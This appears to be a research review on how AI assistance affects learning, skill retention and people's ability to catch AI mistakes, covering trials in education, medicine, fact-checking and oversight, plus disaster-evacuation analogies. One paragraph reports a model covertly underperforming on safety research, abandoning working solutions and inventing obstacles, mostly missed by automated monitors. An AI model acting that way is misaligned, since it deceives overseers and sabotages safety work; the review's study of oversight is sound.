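*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit even from an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI then scored about 63.5 percent on a test without it, compared with 56.3 percent for the others. A week later the scores were 53.9 and 50.0 percent. With so few students, the second gap could be due to chance, but graders also preferred the essays that the AI group wrote unaided that week.

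Most of the students who used AI worked alongside it, mainly by asking for explanations. About 9 percent, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them. This smaller group handed in better essays on the first day, but a week later, when they worked without AI, their essays were no longer better. Students who were allowed to use AI spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching.

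*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ran for full university terms with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes started using them immediately and which waited a term. Many of the tools were coaches that answered with questions, or tutors that set practice problems. On exams taken without AI, students in the classes that started immediately scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than students in the waiting classes, enough to lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu,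 had also run the Turkish experiment.

The trial is good evidence that training with AI does not have to prevent people from learning to work without it. But an instructor who has just built a tool may also teach more carefully, and the design cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the tool. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT on their own. If many did, the trial compared well-designed AI with ordinary use of AI, and cannot show how either group would have done in a course without AI. Li and colleagues also had too few classes to tell which tools worked.

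In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the research organisation NBER, the researchers report that during occasional outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had.

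The improvement during outages also grew the longer agents had used the assistant. After one month, agents working without it were hardly faster than they had been before it arrived, but after three months they were faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning showed this improvement during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. This suggests that following advice does not always get in the way of learning.

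This evidence is weaker than a randomized trial because the company did not schedule the outages at random. The estimated time saved was, if anything, larger during outages than when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have caused that, so the chats during outages were probably not typical. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents had given good answers.

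### Answers, effort and feedback

The most obvious difference between these experiments is whether the AI did the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews three experiments that randomly varied the form of help, the first of which is the Turkish one. In the second, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, a much larger gain than in any of the experiments described so far. The learners did the task and the AI commented on it, which is the reverse of oversight, where a person checks the AI's work.

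The third experiment suggests that more effort is not always better. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Direct advice nearly tripled the odds that students revised their work, compared with prompts that only asked them to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts. This result is more about how to get learners working than about what they learn, because revising an essay on request does not show that a student can write a good one alone.

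In most other experiments, learners decided how much work to hand over to the AI. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. The programmers and the undergraduates showed the same pattern. But no experiment in Fan's review randomly assigned how people actually used the AI, so the pattern may arise because more able or more motivated people prefer to ask for explanations.

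The instructions probably mattered too. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same, so it made sense for them to hand the work to the AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, gave everyone equal time and tied payment to performance. A trainee with a deadline is more like the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study.

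AI can give learners feedback or remove it. The AI tutor in the Turkish experiment could reliably tell students whether their answers were right, and the support agents saw how each customer reacted to a suggestion. The programmers without AI got feedback from error messages, most of which the programmers with AI never saw. Someone who learns a job by reviewing a reliable AI's output would also see few mistakes to learn from.

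How long researchers waited before testing people does not explain why some found a loss and others a gain.

| Experiment | Time of the unaided test | AI group compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Same lesson | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Same session | 0.74 standard deviations lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session | 0.28 standard deviations higher |
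| Contractor and Reyes | One week later | 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Li and colleagues | Course exams | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Barcaui | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |

The last row is an experiment with 120 people, summarised by Fan, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot took a surprise test. It has the longest delay in the table, and the loss had not disappeared. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use, which is a different measure from the delay before a test. Only repeated tests of the same people can show whether an early gap widens or closes. Contractor and Reyes tested the same students twice, and the AI group's advantage shrank by nearly half within a week.

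### From one task to a career

The experiments show that an AI that gives people answers can cause them to learn less from a task. The harm depends on the design, since the Turkish tutor and chatbot ran on the same model but affected learning differently. Neither experiment shows what happens to someone who works with AI for ten years, and nobody followed up with the 52 participants in the Trio experiment. A programmer who knows little about Trio after an hour may learn it the following week, when some code breaks and the assistant can't fix it. Or the same small loss may recur with every new tool, until the programmer lacks the skills to solve problems that the assistant can't.

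Evidence on people at different stages of a career is scarce. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers' later work without the assistant improved, but junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognize what was good in a draft and adopt it. If that pattern is common, AI would improve the skills of today's experts while doing less for the people meant to replace them, which is close to what Brookings fears. However, the juniors' lack of improvement does not show that the AI held them back.

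Records of ordinary use give some reason for concern. Fan describes data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed over the same period, so ChatGPT may not be the only cause, but the pattern looks like the Turkish result on a larger scale.

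These experiments also used models that are now old, GPT-4 for the Turkish students and GPT-4o for the programmers. A newer chatbot that is almost always right at school mathematics gives students even less reason to work through a problem themselves, although it could also be a better tutor. Shen and Tamkin have not tested coding agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, but they expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people would not even have to think about what to ask.

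Running such an experiment over several years would be difficult, because the comparison group would have to avoid AI the whole time. Shen and Tamkin had trouble ensuring this even for tasks that took about an hour. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25 percent did, despite firmer warnings.

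## Experiments on whether people catch the AI's mistakes

These experiments test whether people notice the AI's mistakes while they are using it, whereas the learning experiments tested what people knew after the AI was taken away. Researchers give people a set of cases with AI advice, some of which is wrong, and compare their accuracy with their accuracy when they work alone.

Some researchers plant errors in the AI's advice, which lets them decide how many there are and how serious they are. Others use a real model's own mistakes, which are more realistic but may fall on cases that people also find hard. Either way, the comparison with unaided work matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but a trainee who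 would have made the same mistake alone would also match it.

### A worked example

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a system built on a language model, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant errors in CORA's answers. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the results are less reassuring when the published counts are split by whether CORA was right.

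| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned 17 of their 48 initially correct answers after seeing its advice. In the other 44 cases, the physician had also started out wrong, and none reached the right answer. The advice still helped overall because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

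The physicians did not always defer to CORA. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they changed to its answer in 110 of 171 cases and stayed wrong in the other 61. The cited sources seem to have influenced them strongly. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a misleading source is probably easier to find for a confusing question.

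### How far experience protects people

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced radiologists resist bad advice better than beginners. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

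| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which radiologists were experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

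Dratsch and colleagues did not test how the radiologists read the mammograms without AI suggestions, so part of the drop could come from harder images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and gave wrong advice for 12 of 40 images. If real errors are rarer, people may be even less ready for them.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. These figures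 do not cover aneurysms that the AI missed.

Both experiments support the claim that people with less skill catch fewer errors. But experts also differ from beginners in confidence and seniority, and neither study included experts who were out of practice. Such experts might respond like beginners, or they might remember enough to stay suspicious of the AI's advice.

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25 percent. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate was higher among cases where an expert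 with a correct judgment received wrong advice. Good advice corrected a wrong judgment in only 29 assessments. Experts did not abandon correct judgments more often under time pressure, but when they did, their estimates were further off than without it.

People can also be too reluctant to accept AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people noticed something the AI had failed to point out.

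### Doctors who receive faulty advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

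Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases in the faulty-advice group, compared with 90.5 percent in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The physicians who consulted it therefore probably lost more than the average.

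The course did not make the physicians immune to faulty advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did better with good advice than with faulty advice, but not that they did worse with faulty advice than they would have done alone.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did include people working alone. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it.

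In a later experiment, people who could consult AI were right 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people without it, yet their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6. The AI group's accuracy rose to 17 percent when people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically, with no money at stake, people almost never declined.

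These participants weren't necessarily careless, because chatbots are often right about films, and newer models the researchers tried answered most of the questions correctly. The result matters for oversight because a reviewer who doesn't know the answer should pass the case to someone who does, and a confident AI answer seems to make people less likely to do that.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

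Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which staff at Kenyan clinics had asked a language model for advice during their ordinary work. The physicians judged 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful, most often because the model recommended an unsuitable medicine. Staff fully adopted this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

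Harmful advice from the model appeared in the final notes in 58 percent of cases, while staff made changes in response to the model in 38 percent of all consultations. If staff could recognise harmful advice, they should have adopted it less often than other advice, and these figures give no sign that they did. The comparison is rough, because harmful advice may have come up more in consultations where the model recommended many changes. The model also reduced a risk in the staff's own notes in 118 consultations, so the clinics may well have been safer with it.

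### When the AI is the stronger partner

A person who checks a better-performing AI can make the result worse. In the CORA experiment, physicians corrected 31 of the system's wrong answers but changed 67 of its right answers to wrong ones. Physicians scored 82.6 percent with CORA's help, while CORA alone would have scored 87.5 percent.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than people, adding a person typically lowered its performance. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the average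 loss of 0.23 disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an update on generative AI by the same three researchers, found the loss again. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers did only small checks of the agents' work.

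The meta-analyses measure overall performance, which is a harder test than error detection. Gaube and colleagues describe synergy, where person and AI together outperform either alone, as the most demanding form of effective oversight. An overseer who falls short of synergy can still be useful if the few errors they catch are the dangerous ones. Brooks identified the same problem in scoring weather forecasters by their average error. But the overseer must also know when to leave the AI alone, and one who often misjudges this will do more harm as the AI improves.

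### What people check when they supervise agents

AI agents produce more work than one person can read, so their supervisors have to choose what to look at. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who oversee coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the results, experienced developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent would follow it. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of a program. But the code can be wrong even if the plan is sound, and unit tests can catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

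Developers therefore skipped much of the code, so they knew less about the program they had to review. This made even simple problems hard to find and fix. They relied too much on the agent when working slightly outside their expertise, such as in an unfamiliar programming language. This suggests that good supervision draws on detailed knowledge of the language as well as general experience. The interviews do not show how many faults the developers missed.

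*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports that most participants in workshops on overseeing an AI exam grader started by regrading every test and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon decided this was impractical and proposed checking only tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students whom the AI might have failed by giving too few points. This saves time, but it works only if the AI makes its mistakes where reviewers expect them. It also gives reviewers much less practice at grading, which is presumably how they learned to recognize unusual answers.

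Staff sometimes notice problems that automated checks miss. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. The staff presumably knew the work well enough to recognise a working solution. It is unclear whether they caught most cases.

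### Using AI to check AI

People checking an AI's work can use a model to look up evidence, point out flaws, divide a long task into small questions or argue the opposite case, while still making the final judgment themselves. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight, and they hope it will let people judge work that they could not have produced or checked by themselves.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers and an AI fact-checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the majority vote of several workers was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time and the workers 71.3 percent. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident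 and the workers' verdict elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then gave different groups of workers different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's opinion, worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers with this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, not significantly more than the 61.5 percent without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86 percent when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3 percent accuracy when it used a majority vote of workers who saw only the evidence.

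The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, who now had more practice, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences. On the difficult sentences, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving the pool. Even so, the AI's help seems to have partly substituted for skill that people could gain through practice, and some kinds of help made them less accurate once they had that skill.

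The physicians who used CORA also received sources, but saw them alongside its answer. That may be why evidence helped the fact-checkers without misleading them, while apparent support for a wrong answer was associated with physicians abandoning a right one. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test on tasks closer to AI oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Three workers voting without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7 percent of the items, the workers were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always chose the right side when they disagreed would have scored 78.0 percent.

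The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and suggested answers to those it was confident about.

| Workers' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
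| All items, smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but workers corrected far fewer of the model's errors. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans. In one set of tasks, they identified 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. Offering a list of alternative answers did not solve the problem. In a set of tasks about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. Gemini's method often left workers little to work out, because in one set it had already filled in 96 percent of the smaller answers.

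Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not show that the help caused the decline. Still, the decline was similar for two different models and methods. The study also found that errors by people and models were less correlated (0.41) than errors by Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), which is a reason not to replace human checkers with a second model. People lose some of this advantage when help leads them to repeat a model's mistakes.

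Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit in two smaller studies with GPT-4. In one, 192 people answered questions that required specialist knowledge, after being told that the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

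Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They think much of the gain may have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This is a simpler strategy than questioning the model closely, which Bowman and colleagues had suggested as the explanation. It works only when people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming less common as models improve.

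So far, AI help seems to need human expertise more than it replaces it. However, these experiments mostly used online workers without specialist training, and none compared novices with AI help to experts without it. Better ways to check AI answers could also change this conclusion. Shi and colleagues suggest that models may need to produce evidence, tests or small checkable tasks that let people judge answers they couldn't produce themselves. People would then need less skill at the original task, but they would have to know whether a test was adequate, and the developers who trusted passing unit tests could get that wrong.

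### No long-term test of error detection

No study appears to have followed the same people through long use of AI and then measured how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. Jain and colleagues came closest by returning to the same pool of workers, but those workers were gaining practice at the task rather than losing it. Vaccaro and colleagues say the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish how working with AI affects skill retention.

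To fill this gap, Gan and Gan propose recording the work people still do themselves and repeatedly testing how well they catch the AI's mistakes. Until then, researchers have to infer the effect of lost practice from differences between beginners and experts. These comparisons could overstate the loss, because experts may remember what errors look like long after they stop doing the work. They could also understate the danger, because people who have lost their skill may still have an expert's confidence and authority.

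## Trials of ways to keep people able to judge for themselves

Nobody has tracked how well people detect errors over years of AI use, so nobody can be sure which measures preserve that skill. Schools, airlines, hospitals and researchers have tried or proposed several. Measures for disasters are mostly meant to make people willing to act on their own judgment, while those for workplaces are mostly meant to keep people in practice.

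### What Kamaishi's schools taught

Several years before the 2011 tsunami, Katada began working with schools in Kamaishi, a port city in Iwate Prefecture. He gave pupils the city's hazard map, which showed how far officials expected a tsunami to reach, and told them not to believe it, because it was based on past tsunamis and the next one could be bigger. *Consciousness of Disaster Risk and Tsunami Evacuation* (Sun, Yamori and colleagues, 2013) translates this rule as "do not completely trust any kind of disaster estimate". Katada also taught pupils to do the best they could in any situation, and to be the first to leave, because other people follow someone who is already running.

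Two neighbouring schools in the Unosumai district stood outside the map's danger zone. When the shaking stopped on 11 March, the junior high school pupils ran for a care home that the two schools had used in joint drills. The elementary school first sent its pupils to an upper floor, but they soon followed the older pupils. People at the care home noticed that the cliff behind it was crumbling, so the group moved to a second building further up, and then higher still as the wave came in. The tsunami wrecked both schools and flooded the care home. All of the roughly 580 pupils and teachers who had fled survived.

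Five of the nearly 3,000 elementary and junior high school pupils in Kamaishi died, none of them while in a school's care. More than 1,000 people in the city died or went missing. Newspapers called the children's survival the "miracle of Kamaishi".

People have since disputed both the word "miracle" and the explanation. A member of staff at one of the two schools died, and the city stopped using the word partly out of regard for bereaved families. Some former pupils have said that they mostly followed their teachers along a route they had practised, which would mean the escape depended less on the children's independent judgment. Schools without Katada's lessons also did well. Richard Lloyd Parry, in *Ghosts of the Tsunami* (2017), reports that 75 children died in the care of their teachers that day, all but one at Okawa primary school in Ishinomaki, which had held no evacuation drills. Adults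 in Kamaishi also left quickly. In a 2011 survey by a Japanese crisis-management institute, 90 percent of respondents there had done so, compared with 60 percent in Natori, on the flatter coast to the south.

Better evidence for the lessons comes from Kamaishi Elementary School. Nearly all of its 184 pupils had gone home early that day and had no teacher to tell them what to do, yet all 184 survived, and some persuaded their families to leave. The lessons probably helped, but nobody can say how many lives they saved, because there was no comparison group of similar children who had not had them.

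The adults of Unosumai had also practised evacuating and were willing to act, but they had practised going to the wrong place. About a week before the tsunami, they held their drill at a two-storey disaster centre instead of on high ground, because elderly people could reach it more easily. On 11 March about 200 people went there, and only 25 are confirmed to have survived.

The programme took years of lesson time. The main objection to it is that people who learn to distrust official estimates may also ignore correct warnings. Katada's version limits this risk because it taught pupils to doubt a map only when it showed they were safe. People overseeing an AI system could likewise be taught to check its all-clears more carefully than its alarms. This takes extra work, and it suits only jobs where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

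### Timing one person's escape

In Okitsu, the coastal district in Kochi Prefecture, Sun and colleagues found that people overestimated how fast they could escape. In a survey in January 2012, more than a quarter of respondents thought they could reach a shelter within five minutes. Survivors of the 2011 tsunami had taken almost 30 minutes, including the time before they set off.

The researchers therefore developed the single-person drill. One resident walks from home to a shelter with a GPS device while two schoolchildren film the journey. One child also times it, and the other notes problems such as a steep path or a bridge that might collapse. The team then plays the recording beside a map that shows the walker and a simulated tsunami moving over the same period. An 80-year-old can see whether the water would have reached them, and can try another route.

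The drill gives residents a measurement instead of a guess, and it involves people whom a community drill might leave out. It is slow because each drill covers one resident, and Okitsu had about 1,000. Sun and colleagues describe the method but do not test whether participants evacuate sooner. There is reason to doubt that they do, since Okitsu residents who had attended ordinary drills were no more likely to evacuate after the 2014 earthquake than those who had not. The simulated wave is also an official estimate, so a resident who beats it by three minutes may feel safer than Katada would want.

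### A trigger agreed in advance

Takenouchi and Yamori proposed a "disaster response switch" to help people who put off deciding whether to evacuate. Before the rainy season, residents meet and agree on what will prompt them to leave. They combine official data, such as a warning level or a river gauge, with signs they choose themselves, such as water reaching a certain step. The official data can give earlier notice, and the local sign shows them that the danger applies to their own street. Because residents set the trigger, an official order is no longer their only permission to leave, which may loosen the double bind.

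How they combine the signals matters a lot. Suppose the official warning comes before 80 percent of floods and in 30 percent of storms that cause no flood, while the local sign appears before 60 percent of floods and in 10 percent of storms that cause no flood. If the two signals are independent, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Floods that trigger evacuation | Harmless storms that trigger evacuation |
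|---|---|---|
| Leave on either signal | 92% | 37% |
| Leave only on both | 48% | 3% |

A group that leaves only when its own signal confirms the official one would stay at home during more than half of all floods. Leaving on either signal is much safer but means more unnecessary nights in a shelter, and people may then stop following the rule.

The switch requires little beyond meetings and someone to watch the signs. The main objection is that residents can choose a bad sign, as the people in Hiroshima might have done if they had relied on their experience of the mountain. No trial appears to have compared neighbourhoods that have a switch with similar ones that don't.

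### Committees that read the river themselves

The best-documented case of a community acting independently of central orders comes from San Pedro Masahuat, a municipality of about 33,000 people in El Salvador. *Non-overdependent response to government-issued disaster information* (Nakano and Yamori, 2018) describes how its volunteer disaster committees handled a tropical depression in October 2011. The storm brought the country's heaviest rainfall since records began in 1969, and 35 people died nationwide. It flooded 1,151 homes in San Pedro Masahuat, but nobody there died.

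The town and foreign aid agencies had set up the committees and given them radios to receive warnings. In a drill three weeks before the storm, members practised waiting for an alert and then evacuating. During the storm, however, committees met before the alert reached the level that required them to, and the one in El Porvenir decided on its own to open a shelter. They also used the radios to send each other rain and river readings, although the system's designers had meant information to flow only from the top down.

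On the evening of 11 October, the national authorities ordered the southern villages to evacuate. The next day, observers upstream reported the river at 2.5 metres. A government study had put the danger level for flooding downstream at 4.5 metres, so some villages stayed. On 16 October the upstream level was only 3 metres, but the river was rising fast further down. The leader in El Achiotal radioed the town office that his community was in danger and was leaving, and 215 people went. More than 200 from nearby villages followed.

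These villagers checked a central instruction against their own measurements. They first declined to follow it, and later left without a new instruction. An AI overseer has to do something very similar. But the villagers still relied on central information, because they used the government's forecasts and its 4.5-metre threshold throughout. They may also have been lucky, so the absence of deaths does not prove that staying on 12 October was right.

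Nakano and Yamori attribute the committees' independence partly to history. Landless farmers and refugees from the civil war had settled the south of the municipality, and their leaders constantly spoke of "my community". They already organised everyday matters, such as guarding donated seed. Before the storm, committees had persuaded the town and aid agencies to let them keep a rescue truck and boats. A Japanese suburb or a hospital department could not easily copy this history, but an institution can let local people hold equipment and make decisions.

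The burden fell mainly on volunteers, who watched the river day and night. Nakano and Yamori acknowledge that other residents may come to depend on the committee as they once did on the government. The evidence is a single case with no comparison town, and Nakano was observing a response he had helped to organise, since he worked in the town's risk-management office during the storm.

### Minimum practice for pilots

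In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training, because constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Gan and Gan report that three years later a government auditor found the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying.

Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This minimum seems too low to keep hand-flying precise. The long-haul pilots in the Munich simulator test made two to four landings a month, well above the minimum, and still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The rule also does little to maintain skill in navigation and keeping track of the flight, where Casner's pilots had the most trouble.

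Nuclear regulators require a reactor operator who has not worked enough shifts in a quarter to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

The evidence for such rules is observational. Pilots with more recent practice fly better, but nobody has randomly assigned airlines to different minimums. The practice also takes up crew and simulator time. An organisation may meet the minimum without preserving the skill, since landings are easier to count than judgment is to measure. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI checkers adopt the three elements of the reactor rules (minimum practice, regular unaided tests and a supervised return) but set the minimum by how many errors reviewers need to catch instead of by hours.

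### Practising without AI, and who bears the cost

The simplest way to preserve unaided skill is to switch the AI off for some of the work. Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) proposes regular training in making clinical decisions without AI. Before a colonoscopy, its author asked his gastroenterologist about the risk of deskilling. The doctor had an AI screen in the room but said he tried not to rely on it, an informal version of the same idea that can't be verified.

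No trial seems to have tested AI-free periods. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that such periods are enough to preserve skill, because doctors there still did nearly half of their procedures without AI. If AI caused the fall in their unaided detection rate, that much practice did not prevent it. The doctors may also have needed feedback on what they missed.

The strongest objection to having clinicians practice without AI is that it harms patients. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI raised cancer detection by 6.7 percentage points. If a clinic turned the AI off for a tenth of its screening, it would find about 7 fewer of every 1,000 cancers. To make up for this, practicing without AI would have to raise detection by about 0.7 percentage points in the other nine tenths. That might be achievable, but it would not help a woman whose cancer the clinic missed on an AI-free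 day, and she probably would not have agreed to take part.

Simulation avoids most of this harm. Radiologists could read old scans without AI and then learn what the patient turned out to have. No current patient would be affected, and the radiologists could practice on many more rare or misleading cases than they would see in a normal week. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional clinical training. The review is some of the best evidence for any of the workplace measures, although it concerns learning a skill, not keeping one through years of AI use.

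Simulation still takes staff away from patients. It may also lack the variety of real work, and people may concentrate harder when they know it is an exercise. Simulation seems clearly better than AI-free days when good archives or simulators exist and the AI is much better than the person. When the AI and the person perform about equally well, turning the AI off does patients little harm and gives more realistic practice.

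### Planting errors for reviewers to find

An organisation can insert known errors into the work that reviewers check, then count how many the reviewers catch. Unlike unaided practice, this tests error detection directly. Software engineers have long tested their checks this way, and airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

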